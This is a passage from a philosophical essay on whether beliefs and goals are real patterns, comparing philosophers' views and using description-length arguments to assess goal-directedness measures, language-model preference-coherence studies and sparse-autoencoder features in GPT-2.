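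Davidson's analogy would be more convincing if we knew which conversions between interpretations are permitted. Decision theorists have proved which are permitted for the values of an ideally consistent chooser, but there is no equally exact result for all of a person's beliefs.

An interpreter who follows Davidson looks for the account that makes most sense of everything Juliet says and does. The interpreter would presumably conclude that Juliet believes in equality, because this fits well with her other opinions, and that Juliet's reactions are irrational. Davidson holds that people's reasons cause their actions, because each mental event is also a physical event.

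### Churchland's bet

Dennett also likes the idea that belief reports are indirect measurements, which he credits to Churchland. But Churchland draws a conclusion from it that is much less favorable to belief. He thinks an utterance is a projection of a richer state, which would make it like a shadow. A tin can casts a round shadow when lit from above and a rectangular one when lit from the side. Both shadows are accurate, but a theory of them would explain little about the can. Juliet's arguments and her grading might likewise be two projections of a single complicated state. Churchland would presumably want to study that state and stop asking whether she "believes" in equality.

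Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace belief talk, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett calls this a hunch, since a more accurate theory may still take too much work to use.

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks Dennett is uncharitable and makes a better case for Churchland. Suppose you want to text someone what a friend is doing. "She's in the kitchen making tea" is far shorter than a list of the position and velocity of every particle in her body. But the recipient could in principle work out the short message from the long one, though not the long one from the short one. Noise exists only in people's descriptions of matter, not in matter itself. Someone who wants a complete account of what exists therefore has no reason to care how much space a shorter description saves.

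Champagne then replies on Dennett's behalf that every science uses short descriptions. Newton's laws are useful because they replace long tables of planetary positions, and they leave out most details. If noise disqualified a description, it would disqualify neuroscience too.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to list every particle, but Churchland can accept that all theories compress and bet that another theory will compress better than folk psychology. Suppose folk psychology gets 90% of yes-or-no predictions about Ana right, and a future neuroscience gets 97%. A record of a thousand of her choices would take 469 bits with folk psychology and 194 with neuroscience, saving 275 bits. But if the neuroscientist needs even one extra bit of information about Ana's brain for each prediction, he needs another 1,000 bits, and the saving disappears unless he is recording from her brain anyway.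 Neuroscience could therefore compress better than folk psychology in the laboratory but not in everyday life.

### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. He is a *dispositionalist*, meaning he identifies a belief with a cluster of tendencies. He models his view on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of believing that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tends to skate warily, warn other skaters, agree when people say the ice is thin, and imagine disasters. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel emphasises tendencies to have certain experiences and draw certain conclusions, as well as tendencies to act.

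People can have some of these tendencies without the others, so Schwitzgebel compares believing to a personality trait such as extraversion. He gives the example of gradually forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it. Later he could only pick it out from similar names, and eventually he couldn't even do that. There was no precise moment when he stopped believing that this was the man's name.

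A plain yes or no to whether Juliet believes in equality is sometimes good enough. If we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she does. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, the student can fairly say that she doesn't. To describe her carefully, we have to say how she reacts in different circumstances.

Schwitzgebel's best argument against Fodor is the Problem of Causal Specification, from *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). When Ana picks up her umbrella, she might be acting on the thought that it will rain, that it will rain before six, that it will probably rain on her way to work, or on several of these together. If beliefs are separate inner sentences, there must be an exact answer about which thoughts she acted on, however hard it is to discover. Dispositionalists can say that all these descriptions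 pick out the same tendencies, some more precisely than others.

His argument from cases like Juliet's is weaker. In the 2022 paper he says Fodor's approach makes it natural to think of belief as yes-or-no, because nobody can half-store a sentence. But in the paper about Juliet he blames the metaphor of a box for this, not the theory. Fodor's theory can also allow for in-between cases, because an inner sentence could play part of the role of a belief, for example by guiding Juliet's arguments but not her grading.

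The most damaging objection is that dispositionalism doesn't explain anything. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, distinguishes "superficial" accounts, which identify a belief with a pattern in surface phenomena, from "deep" accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. If Ana's belief partly consists in a tendency to take an umbrella when it looks like rain, saying she took it because of her belief seems to mean little more than that she tends to do so.

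Schwitzgebel replies that a person can be extraverted without having a switch in the brain set to "E". Inner structures do explain why extraverts go to parties and why Juliet is biased, but we needn't define traits or beliefs in terms of those structures. Dispositionalists leave the search for causes to psychologists. This is reasonable, but it means that dispositionalism by itself doesn't settle whether beliefs cause behaviour.

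### Who decides which tendencies count?

Dispositionalists need to explain why skating warily is part of believing that the ice is thin, while whistling as you skate isn't. In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Devin Sanchez Curry thinks the answer involves people's practice of interpreting each other. According to his *interpretivism*, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. Curry argues that dispositionalists must either accept something like this or give up the claim that belief is superficial. Bruno Mölder defends a related view in *Mind Ascribed* (2010), which ties having a mental state to whether it can be correctly ascribed.

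Other people can still be wrong about what Ana believes, and Curry allows that it may be impossible to know what someone believes. He compares beliefs to colours. A tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, but it is hard to explain why red things form a category without mentioning eyes like ours.

The main difficulty is that Ana could presumably still shelter from the rain if nobody had ever interpreted anybody, just as a tomato would reflect the same light if no one had eyes. Interpretation may explain why we group her tendencies together, but it is less clear how it could make her a believer. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko objects that Curry hasn't explained this.

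In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) raises another problem for interpretivists like himself. People judge belief attributions by many different standards, so interpretivists must either deny that such standards define belief or accept that different standards define it in different contexts. In the second case, Juliet might believe in equality by the standards of a debate but not by those of a student choosing a class. Context would then affect what Juliet believes, whereas for Schwitzgebel it only affects which simplification is acceptable.

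### Useful fictions

In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane and Farkas (2026) treat belief attributions as useful models of people's unconscious dispositions, and deny that these attributions report robust, enduring states. A model can be useful without being accurate in every respect. On this view, "Juliet believes in equality" would be a model that fits her arguments well but her grading badly.

*Fictionalists* go further and say that belief talk isn't literally true. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), Adam Toon argues that we talk about minds as if they contained things like the words and notes people use in public. If Ana had written "rain today" in a notebook, she might look at it and take her umbrella. When we say she believes it will rain, we talk as if she had a note like that in her head. *Mental Fictionalism* (2022), edited by Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Toon, collects several versions of the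 idea. Fictionalists can describe Juliet using whichever story fits the occasion, or a story in which she has two conflicting notes.

Fictionalism can explain why people find it natural to talk about inner sentences even if there aren't any. But Dennett's argument against Rorty also seems to count against fictionalism. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart correctly represents the coast. Similarly, the success of belief talk is puzzling if such talk is false.

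Fictionalists can answer with an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton. If someone asks where Crotone is, we can say that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. Italy isn't a boot, but the answer is useful because Italy is shaped like one. Pretending that Ana has a note in her head may be useful in the same way, because she behaves as if she had one.

A harder objection is that pretending seems to require beliefs and intentions. If nobody literally has any, it is unclear how anyone could pretend. A fictionalist could describe the pretence as a public practice with rules, but she would then have to explain how people follow the rules without appealing to their beliefs about them.

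Posłajko avoids this problem in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) by accepting that beliefs exist but denying that they are real. He relies on David Lewis's idea that some properties are more *natural* than others. Having a certain mass is a natural property because things that share it are alike in an important way, while being either a spoon or a Tuesday is not a natural property. Posłajko denies that having a particular belief is a natural property, and he thinks the everyday concept of belief contains a serious mistake. He can still say it is true that Ana believes it will rain. Juliet's case fits his view well, since an unnatural category may have no sharp boundary.

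Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, objects that the reasons for thinking socially constructed beliefs exist are also reasons for thinking they are real, even by Posłajko's own definition. Money supports this objection, because whether people accept banknotes systematically affects what they can buy, even though nothing about their chemistry makes them money. If belief attributions organise social life in a similar way, calling beliefs unreal may mean only that they aren't part of physics.

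### Content as a gloss

Other philosophers accept that there are inner representations but doubt that their content is as real as Fodor thinks. Frances Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of vision. Marr described a mechanism that smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates where brightness changes most sharply. This usually happens at the edges of objects, so we say that the mechanism detects edges. For Egan, the mathematical calculation is part of the scientific theory, and "edges" is a *gloss* that connects the calculation to what we wanted to explain. In a world where sharp changes in brightness came from shadows, the mechanism would do the same calculation, but we would say that it detects shadows.

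This separates what the mechanism does from how we describe it, so nobody has to find a special relation between neurons and edges. But it makes mistakes harder to explain. If the mechanism responds to a shadow, we want to say it has mistaken the shadow for an edge, but it seems to be mistaken only according to our gloss.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo's "deflationary realism" is a little closer to realism than Egan's view. He thinks cognitive scientists use a model based on public representations, such as maps and sentences, and that the model fits the brain imperfectly but well enough for us to learn something true about it. Neither he nor Egan is mainly concerned with everyday belief. Applied to Juliet, their views suggest that several of her inner states cause her behaviour, and that none of them has to have exactly the content "all races are equally intelligent".

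### Where do real patterns fit?

Dennett distinguishes beliefs from *opinions*, which depend on language. He could therefore say that Juliet has the opinion that all races are equally intelligent, but that her overall behaviour only partly fits the corresponding belief.

To see why, suppose a record of Juliet's behaviour contains 500 remarks and 500 spontaneous reactions, each of which either fits a belief in equality or doesn't. If 95% of her remarks fit but only 20% of her reactions do, the belief accounts for 575 of the 1,000 entries. Even with an efficient code for the exceptions, the record takes 984 bits, compared with 1,000 for the bit map. Attributing the opposite belief does no better. But someone who says that Juliet talks like an egalitarian and reacts like a racist can code the remarks and reactions separately, which takes only 504 bits plus the few needed to state this more complicated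 description. Compression therefore supports Schwitzgebel's advice to describe her tendencies in more detail.

The table compares the answers each philosopher gives or would probably give.

| Position | Is there a fact that doesn't depend on an interpreter? | Is there a matching inner state? | Do beliefs cause behaviour? | Does Juliet believe in equality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and perhaps the opposite too |
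| Davidson | Yes, but nothing that a fully informed interpreter would miss | Not required | Yes | Probably, but she reacts irrationally |
| Dennett | Yes about the patterns, but not always about which one gives her real beliefs | Not required | Yes | It is her opinion, but only partly her belief |
| Schwitzgebel | Yes, but often not a yes-or-no fact | Not required | Left open | In between |
| Curry | No | Not required | Not as parts of a mechanism | It may depend on the standard |
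| Toon | Only about behaviour | No | Not literally | Only as a useful fiction |
| Posłajko | Not about a natural property | Not required | Doubtful | Perhaps no sharp answer |
| Egan and Coelho Mollo | About the inner states, less clearly about their content | Yes, but not an exact match | The inner states do | No direct answer |
| Churchland | There are no beliefs | No | No | We should drop the question |

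### Does mild realism collapse into one of its neighbours?

Dennett's view is distinct from simple instrumentalism, because whether a pattern in Juliet's behaviour continues doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

Dennett could exclude Block's conversation machine by requiring a believer to have a compact mechanism. That position would still differ from Fodor's, because the mechanism needn't contain a separate state for each belief.

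The boundary with fictionalism is less clear, because Toon and Dennett can agree about all of Ana's behaviour and about how well belief talk predicts it. They disagree about whether "Ana believes that it will rain" is literally true. That depends on what people mean by the sentence, which we can't find out by counting bits. If people mean that Ana fits a certain pattern, the sentence can be literally true, but if they mean that something like a note is in her head, Dennett is using "believes" in a different sense. Some philosophers now doubt that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes at all, which would favour Dennett.

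Dennett's position faces the most difficulty when two conflicting interpretations predict equally well, as Brown's and Jones's do. If the observer's choice of interpretation determines what Ella believes, his position is close to interpretivism. If there is no fact of the matter where the interpretations disagree, it is close to Davidson's. Dennett sees no serious obstacle to Davidson's adopting his view, but he doesn't say what would stop him from adopting Davidson's.

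So mild realism is stable for beliefs like Ana's, which any good interpreter would attribute to her, but in a case like Ella's the mild realist has to move towards one of these two neighbouring positions.

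## Can the gain from attributing beliefs and goals be measured?

Dennett never calculated how many bits the intentional stance saves, but we can calculate this for a simple enough animal. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to put food on the left or right of a cage, and the animal goes to the food in 90 of them. We want to send a record of where the animal went to someone who already knows where the food was.

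A model that leaves out the food predicts no better than chance, so the record takes 100 bits. If we assume that the animal wants the food and can tell where it is, we predict 90 of the choices correctly. The record then takes 100 × H(0.1), or about 47 bits, plus a few bits to state the goal and the error rate.

But the rule "food on the left, go left; food on the right, go right" makes the same predictions and is just as short, without referring to wanting or knowing. The 53 bits we saved are good evidence that the animal responds to the food, but no evidence that it has a goal.

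Now suppose the experimenter uses 100 different mazes, where the shortest route to the food often starts by leading away from it, and the animal takes the shortest route in 90 of them. The simple rule fails, and a table listing the right turn for each maze takes one bit per maze, which saves nothing. The goal model still takes about 47 bits, plus an explanation of how to find a shortest route. With 100 mazes that explanation could use up the whole saving, but we need it only once, so with 10,000 mazes it would hardly matter. Attributing a goal helps because the goal stays the same while the means of reaching it vary. Ana's belief about rain was likewise shorter to state than a growing list of habits.

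### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They describe a *device* by listing how it responds to each input, and an *agent* by stating what it is trying to achieve and assuming that it usually picks the best action. The test starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

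M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over a list of possible goals. M_d is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over a list of possible devices. The user supplies both lists, a model of the environment, and a record of the system's inputs and responses. The test returns the probability that the system is an agent. A description's length in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gives the data, so each bit by which the agent description is shorter doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

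For the animal in the cage, Orseau and colleagues' formula for agents gives 50.6 bits, slightly more than 47 because it doesn't assume the error rate is known beforehand. If the only device on the list is the left-right rule with a single unknown error rate, that description also takes 50.6 bits, and the probability that the animal is an agent stays at 50%. But the device model in their experiments estimates a separate set of probabilities for each situation. Suppose the food was on each side 50 times and the animal made five mistakes on each. The device description then takes 53.4 bits, and the probability that the animal is an agent rises to 87% for the same behavior. When the two descriptions are this close in length, the probability depends on which devices someone chose to put on the list.

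The differences are larger in their own experiments, where a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can respond only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, while an agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the results in bits.

| What the triangle did | Device description | Agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 moves | 26 | 54 |
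| Turned when it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 moves to reach a balloon 36 moves away | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random 100 times | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent model that allows goals to change. With a fixed goal, the agent description would have taken 133 bits, more than the device description.

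The random triangle shows a limitation of the test. A bit map of 100 moves in four possible directions takes 200 bits, so neither description compresses the data. The test still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares the two descriptions only with each other. Neither pattern is real by Dennett's criterion, but finding that out requires comparing both descriptions with the bit map too.

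A thermostat is close to the borderline. It can be described equally well as a device ("if it is colder than the setting, turn on the heating") or as having a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), because the two descriptions are about the same length. The policy network in the go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but describing it as a device means listing a huge number of weights, while the goal description, "it wants to win at go", is very short.

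That last comparison leaves out the computation needed to find good moves. If the list of devices includes every possible program, one of them contains a general planner and the goal of winning at go. An agent description can then be shorter than the best device description by at most about the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But agents' planning is not penalized, so this could make everything look like an agent, and they propose a larger penalty for complicated goals to compensate. These penalties have no obviously correct size, which is probably why they call the resulting probability subjective and say that it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

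### How goal-directed is a mouse?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the rival device and compare the goal with random choice. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a system that makes one decision with n possible actions, it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here P_β is the behaviour we would expect from a system with the goal in question. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where the utility measures how well the outcome satisfies the goal. If β is zero the system chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the best action. For any given level of success, this is the policy that is otherwise as random as possible, so it builds in no further assumptions about the system. The user supplies the goal,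 the system's behaviour, and a causal model of how its actions affect the outcome. The result is the number of nats by which the goal improves on guessing. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always moves towards the cheese. The animal in the cage, at 90%, scores 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, per choice. Over 100 choices that comes to 53 bits, the same amount we saved by attributing the goal.

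MEG has some properties that fit Dennett's view well. It doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by ten, and it is zero for outcomes the system can't affect. Dennett's lectern also scores zero, because it can do only one thing. Less helpfully, an animal that avoids the food 90 times out of 100 scores as highly on the goal of reaching it as one that reaches it 90 times. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could fix this by giving the first animal a negative score.

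When a system's goal is unknown, researchers can search for the utility function with the highest score. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have achieved it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better. The goal that best compresses a system's behaviour may therefore differ from the one its designers gave it.

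Because MEG compares a goal only with guessing, a reflex gets the maximum score. An animal that follows the left-right rule in the cage scores the same as one that thinks about where the food is. MacDermott and colleagues list other limitations. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be pointless. The score also depends on the situations a system meets, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances might help to distinguish real goals from spurious ones.

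*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion seems too strong. The observer chooses the variables and the candidate goals, but after that she has no influence on the score. Dennett similarly says that taking the intentional stance is optional but doesn't always work.

### A goal for every system

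McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which beliefs and goals one can attribute to a system without contradicting anything it does. They start from a complete account of how the system would respond to any series of inputs, called its policy π. An attribution ε describes an imaginary environment together with an event that counts as success. It is permissible if, for every other policy π′,

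P(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(success at least once | π′, ε)

The system behaves as well as anything could if the world were as ε describes it and success were all that mattered. The environment ε is the one the system supposedly *believes* it is in, which may be nothing like its real one. This gives a set of permissible attributions, each combining beliefs with a goal.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, and that every deterministic system has one that fits only that system's behaviour. The proof works because we can always imagine a world where the system can no longer succeed if it does anything other than what it actually does. A falling stone would then be an agent that believes it must follow the path it takes. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether behaviour can distinguish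 agents from other systems even in principle, and they present the result as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues.

Counting bits largely meets the challenge. A goal of doing exactly what the system does takes as many bits to describe as a list of the system's actions, so it saves none. Orseau and colleagues can exclude such a goal by giving long goals a low prior probability, and MacDermott and colleagues can exclude it by not allowing the system's own actions as a target. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better or more natural. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) had already described the missing requirement, that the intentional stance should improve on the predictions we get from physics.

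The framework does show precisely how beliefs and desires depend on each other. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first attempt. If it succeeds, it enters a room where pressing button A brings a second success. If it fails, it enters an identical-looking room where only button B works. An agent that just wants to succeed at least once should press B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from its behaviour alone might conclude that it thinks it is in the second room, although the first is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues show that attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule if they are updated on the extra assumption that the agent hasn't yet succeeded.

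The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having formed the belief that squaring the number of biscuits gives 49, yet the framework treats these as the same belief. If beliefs are inner sentences, as Fodor argued, these are two different beliefs because the sentences differ.

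### Do language models rank outcomes consistently?

The triangle and the mouse are toy cases. The best-known attempt to measure something like desires in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. Then they fitted this formula to the answers:

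P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model should choose each outcome half the time. The researchers estimate μ and σ for each outcome from some of the model's choices. The fit is good if these estimates also predict the choices that the researchers held back.

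A ranking that fit the preferences well would compress them substantially. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a table of the preferred outcome in each pair takes 124,750 bits, while a ranking of all 500 takes only about 3,770. Even if the ranking got one choice in ten wrong, the ranking and a list of the exceptions would together take about half as many bits as the table.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The rankings produced by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

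Their handling of answer order deserves more suspicion. When a model had no strong preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over the two orders to get a 50–50 preference. The utilities fit the averaged data much better, which supports their reading. But for those pairs, the rule "answer A", which describes the model as a device, predicts its actual answers almost perfectly, while the utilities give each answer a 50% chance. Similarly, the left-right rule did as well as the goal in the cage.

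### What happens when researchers change the questions?

Other researchers have found less consistency. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. Context may matter more than wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording the questions significantly changed a model's choices in 10% of comparisons, while changing the context in which the model was supposedly deployed did so in 37%. If that holds generally, a ranking may describe a model only in one kind of job.

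Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested projectibility by checking whether the preferences extend to new outcomes. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
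|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped more than making them larger, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. This is evidence against coherence rising steadily with scale, at least within this family. The percentages are hard to interpret, because a model fails if its rate of choosing the improved outcome drops even once, such as from 50% to 48%, but would pass every comparison if it never chose any of the seven versions. Ajayi and colleagues show that the models are far from perfectly coherent, but a ranking that fails this test could still predict most choices.

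### One ranking or several?

The inconsistencies might be random errors around a single ranking, or they might have a pattern of their own. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. Suppose a model has one ranking and the same kind of random error for every item. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule on nearly all the tasks by more than chance would explain.

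This doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues. Their formula gives each outcome its own spread, so a single ranking can break the rule if some outcomes are much noisier than others. But the formula can't produce a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred killing the old woman to killing the athlete.

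They suggest that such a model contains several consistent rankings, any of which can determine a given answer. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than a model with one. This resembles the case of Ella, where combining Brown's and Jones's interpretations predicted her behaviour better than either alone. Modelling the answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for humans and one for Gemma 4 31B.

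The rankings are not necessarily separate sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two cities has more people, and describing OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. The model presumably has several unreliable ways of guessing populations, though the method also becomes less reliable at around five rankings. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, they found only one ranking, so something other than multiple rankings must explain any inconsistency there. They say they are describing models *as if* rankings produced their choices, and make no claim about the mechanism.

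Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, report a similar problem with numerical judgments. They asked six models about a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Those preferences are somebody else's, though, so the answers are better evidence of the models' beliefs than of their desires.

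### From ranking to wanting

A more basic difficulty is that a utility formula can fit a model's answers well whether their ordering comes from a desire, a belief about what is good, or a habit of imitating people. A model that knew every city's population would answer the question about cities consistently, and the formula would fit its answers perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it wants cities to be large. A model asked whether it would prefer a kayak or less poverty might likewise be reporting which outcome people usually consider better.

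To tell these apart, we need to test whether the ranking predicts anything besides answers to the same kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the two-option format, but the models were still only stating a preference.

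*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a better test. The researchers first fitted utilities to models' choices in several domains, and all 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then gave the models tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each task came in two versions, one for an outcome the model ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. If the rankings reflected desires, the models should have produced better work for the outcomes they preferred. The paper instead reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

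The result could also occur because a model already does its best at every task, or because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. Ana wouldn't work harder for a prize she thought was imaginary either. As in Dennett's example of the man under the tree, the experiment tests a desire only in combination with a belief, so a failed prediction doesn't show which one the model lacks. For now, the evidence supports attributing to some models a ranking that predicts their answers quite well, but it is much weaker for attributing desires that guide what they do. A good fit also doesn't show what inside the network produces the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the models' activations, but a network can contain information without using it.

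## Are the features found in neural networks real patterns?

Researchers who want to know what produces a model's answers have to look for features inside it rather than read the numbers in an activation one by one, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than an activation has numbers. Each feature has its own direction, meaning a fixed proportion in which many of the numbers rise and fall together. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are active at once.

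### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find these directions, researchers train a second, smaller network called a *sparse autoencoder*. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each layer produces an activation of 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) the model reads. A sparse autoencoder for one of those layers might have a dictionary of 16,384 features.

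The first half of the autoencoder, the *encoder*, calculates how strongly each feature is present. For each feature, it multiplies the 768 numbers by that feature's weights, then adds up the results and a constant. The total is the feature's strength, or zero if the total is negative. In a common variant called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k highest totals and sets the rest to zero. Either way, the result is a sparse code, a list of 16,384 strengths that are nearly all zero.

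The second half, the *decoder*, has a direction for each feature, which is another list of 768 numbers. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds everything up to reconstruct the activation. If x is the activation, f the sparse code and x̂ the reconstruction, then

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here the two W's contain the weights and directions, the two b's contain the constants, and σ sets the unwanted totals to zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

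loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for active features, and λ sets how heavy it is. (TopK doesn't need the penalty, because k already limits how many features are active.)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reconstruct the activation with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third reconstructs it on its own with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty alone favours the third direction.

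Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. After training, they look at the texts in which a feature is most active and label the feature based on those texts.

### Is the sparse code shorter?

The idea of judging these features by description length comes from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then a sparse code for each activation. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the sparse code takes at most about

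L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

For one published GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000, this comes to 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the activation itself.

Suppose an activation has 768 numbers. At 8 bits each, they take 6,144 bits. If 32 features out of 16,384 are active, the formula gives 704 bits, but this includes unnecessary information about the order of the features, as a list of flipped dots did for Dennett's frames. If we instead number the possible sets of 32 features, identifying the active set takes only 330 bits. The strengths take another 256, so the sparse code takes about 590 bits.

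The receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains 16,384 directions of 768 numbers each, or about 100 million bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because its size stays the same however many activations are sent. If the reconstructions were perfect, the bits saved by using the dictionary would make up for its size after about 18,000 activations.

But the reconstructions aren't perfect, so the receiver also needs the errors to recover the activation. Bar code had the same problem, with the exceptions taking up most of the bits. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of exactly this size on GPT-2. With 32 active features, the reconstructions explained 86.2% of the variance in the activations. The errors are then typically a little over a third as large as the original numbers, so each takes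 about 1.4 fewer bits to send. That saves 1,097 bits over 768 numbers, but the sparse code uses 586 of them.

The table repeats this calculation for their other TopK autoencoders. The figures are rough because they rely on the assumption that the errors are spread over the 768 numbers in the same way as the activations.

| Active features | Variance explained | Sparse code (bits) | Saved on the numbers (bits) | Net saving per activation (bits) |
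|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 586 | 1,097 | 511 |
| 48 | 88.2% | 853 | 1,184 | 331 |
| 64 | 89.2% | 1,112 | 1,233 | 121 |
| 80 | 90.2% | 1,365 | 1,287 | −78 |

So the real saving with 32 features is about 8%, not 90%, and the total saving exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 200,000 activations. That is still few compared with the billion on which Gerasimov and colleagues trained each autoencoder. With 80 features, the description is longer than the bit map, although the reconstruction is the best of the four. Rounding the strengths to 5 bits would produce a saving in all four rows but leave their order unchanged.

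By Dennett's criterion, the 32-feature dictionary does describe a real pattern in the activations. But the activations have a much shorter description, because they depend only on GPT-2's weights and the text it has read. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each token takes at most 16 bits to send, and the receiver can run the network to get the activations. The weights take a few billion bits, but the sender transmits them only once. So the case for features, like the case for gliders in the Game of Life, has to rest on their making prediction easier.

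### How large should the dictionary be?

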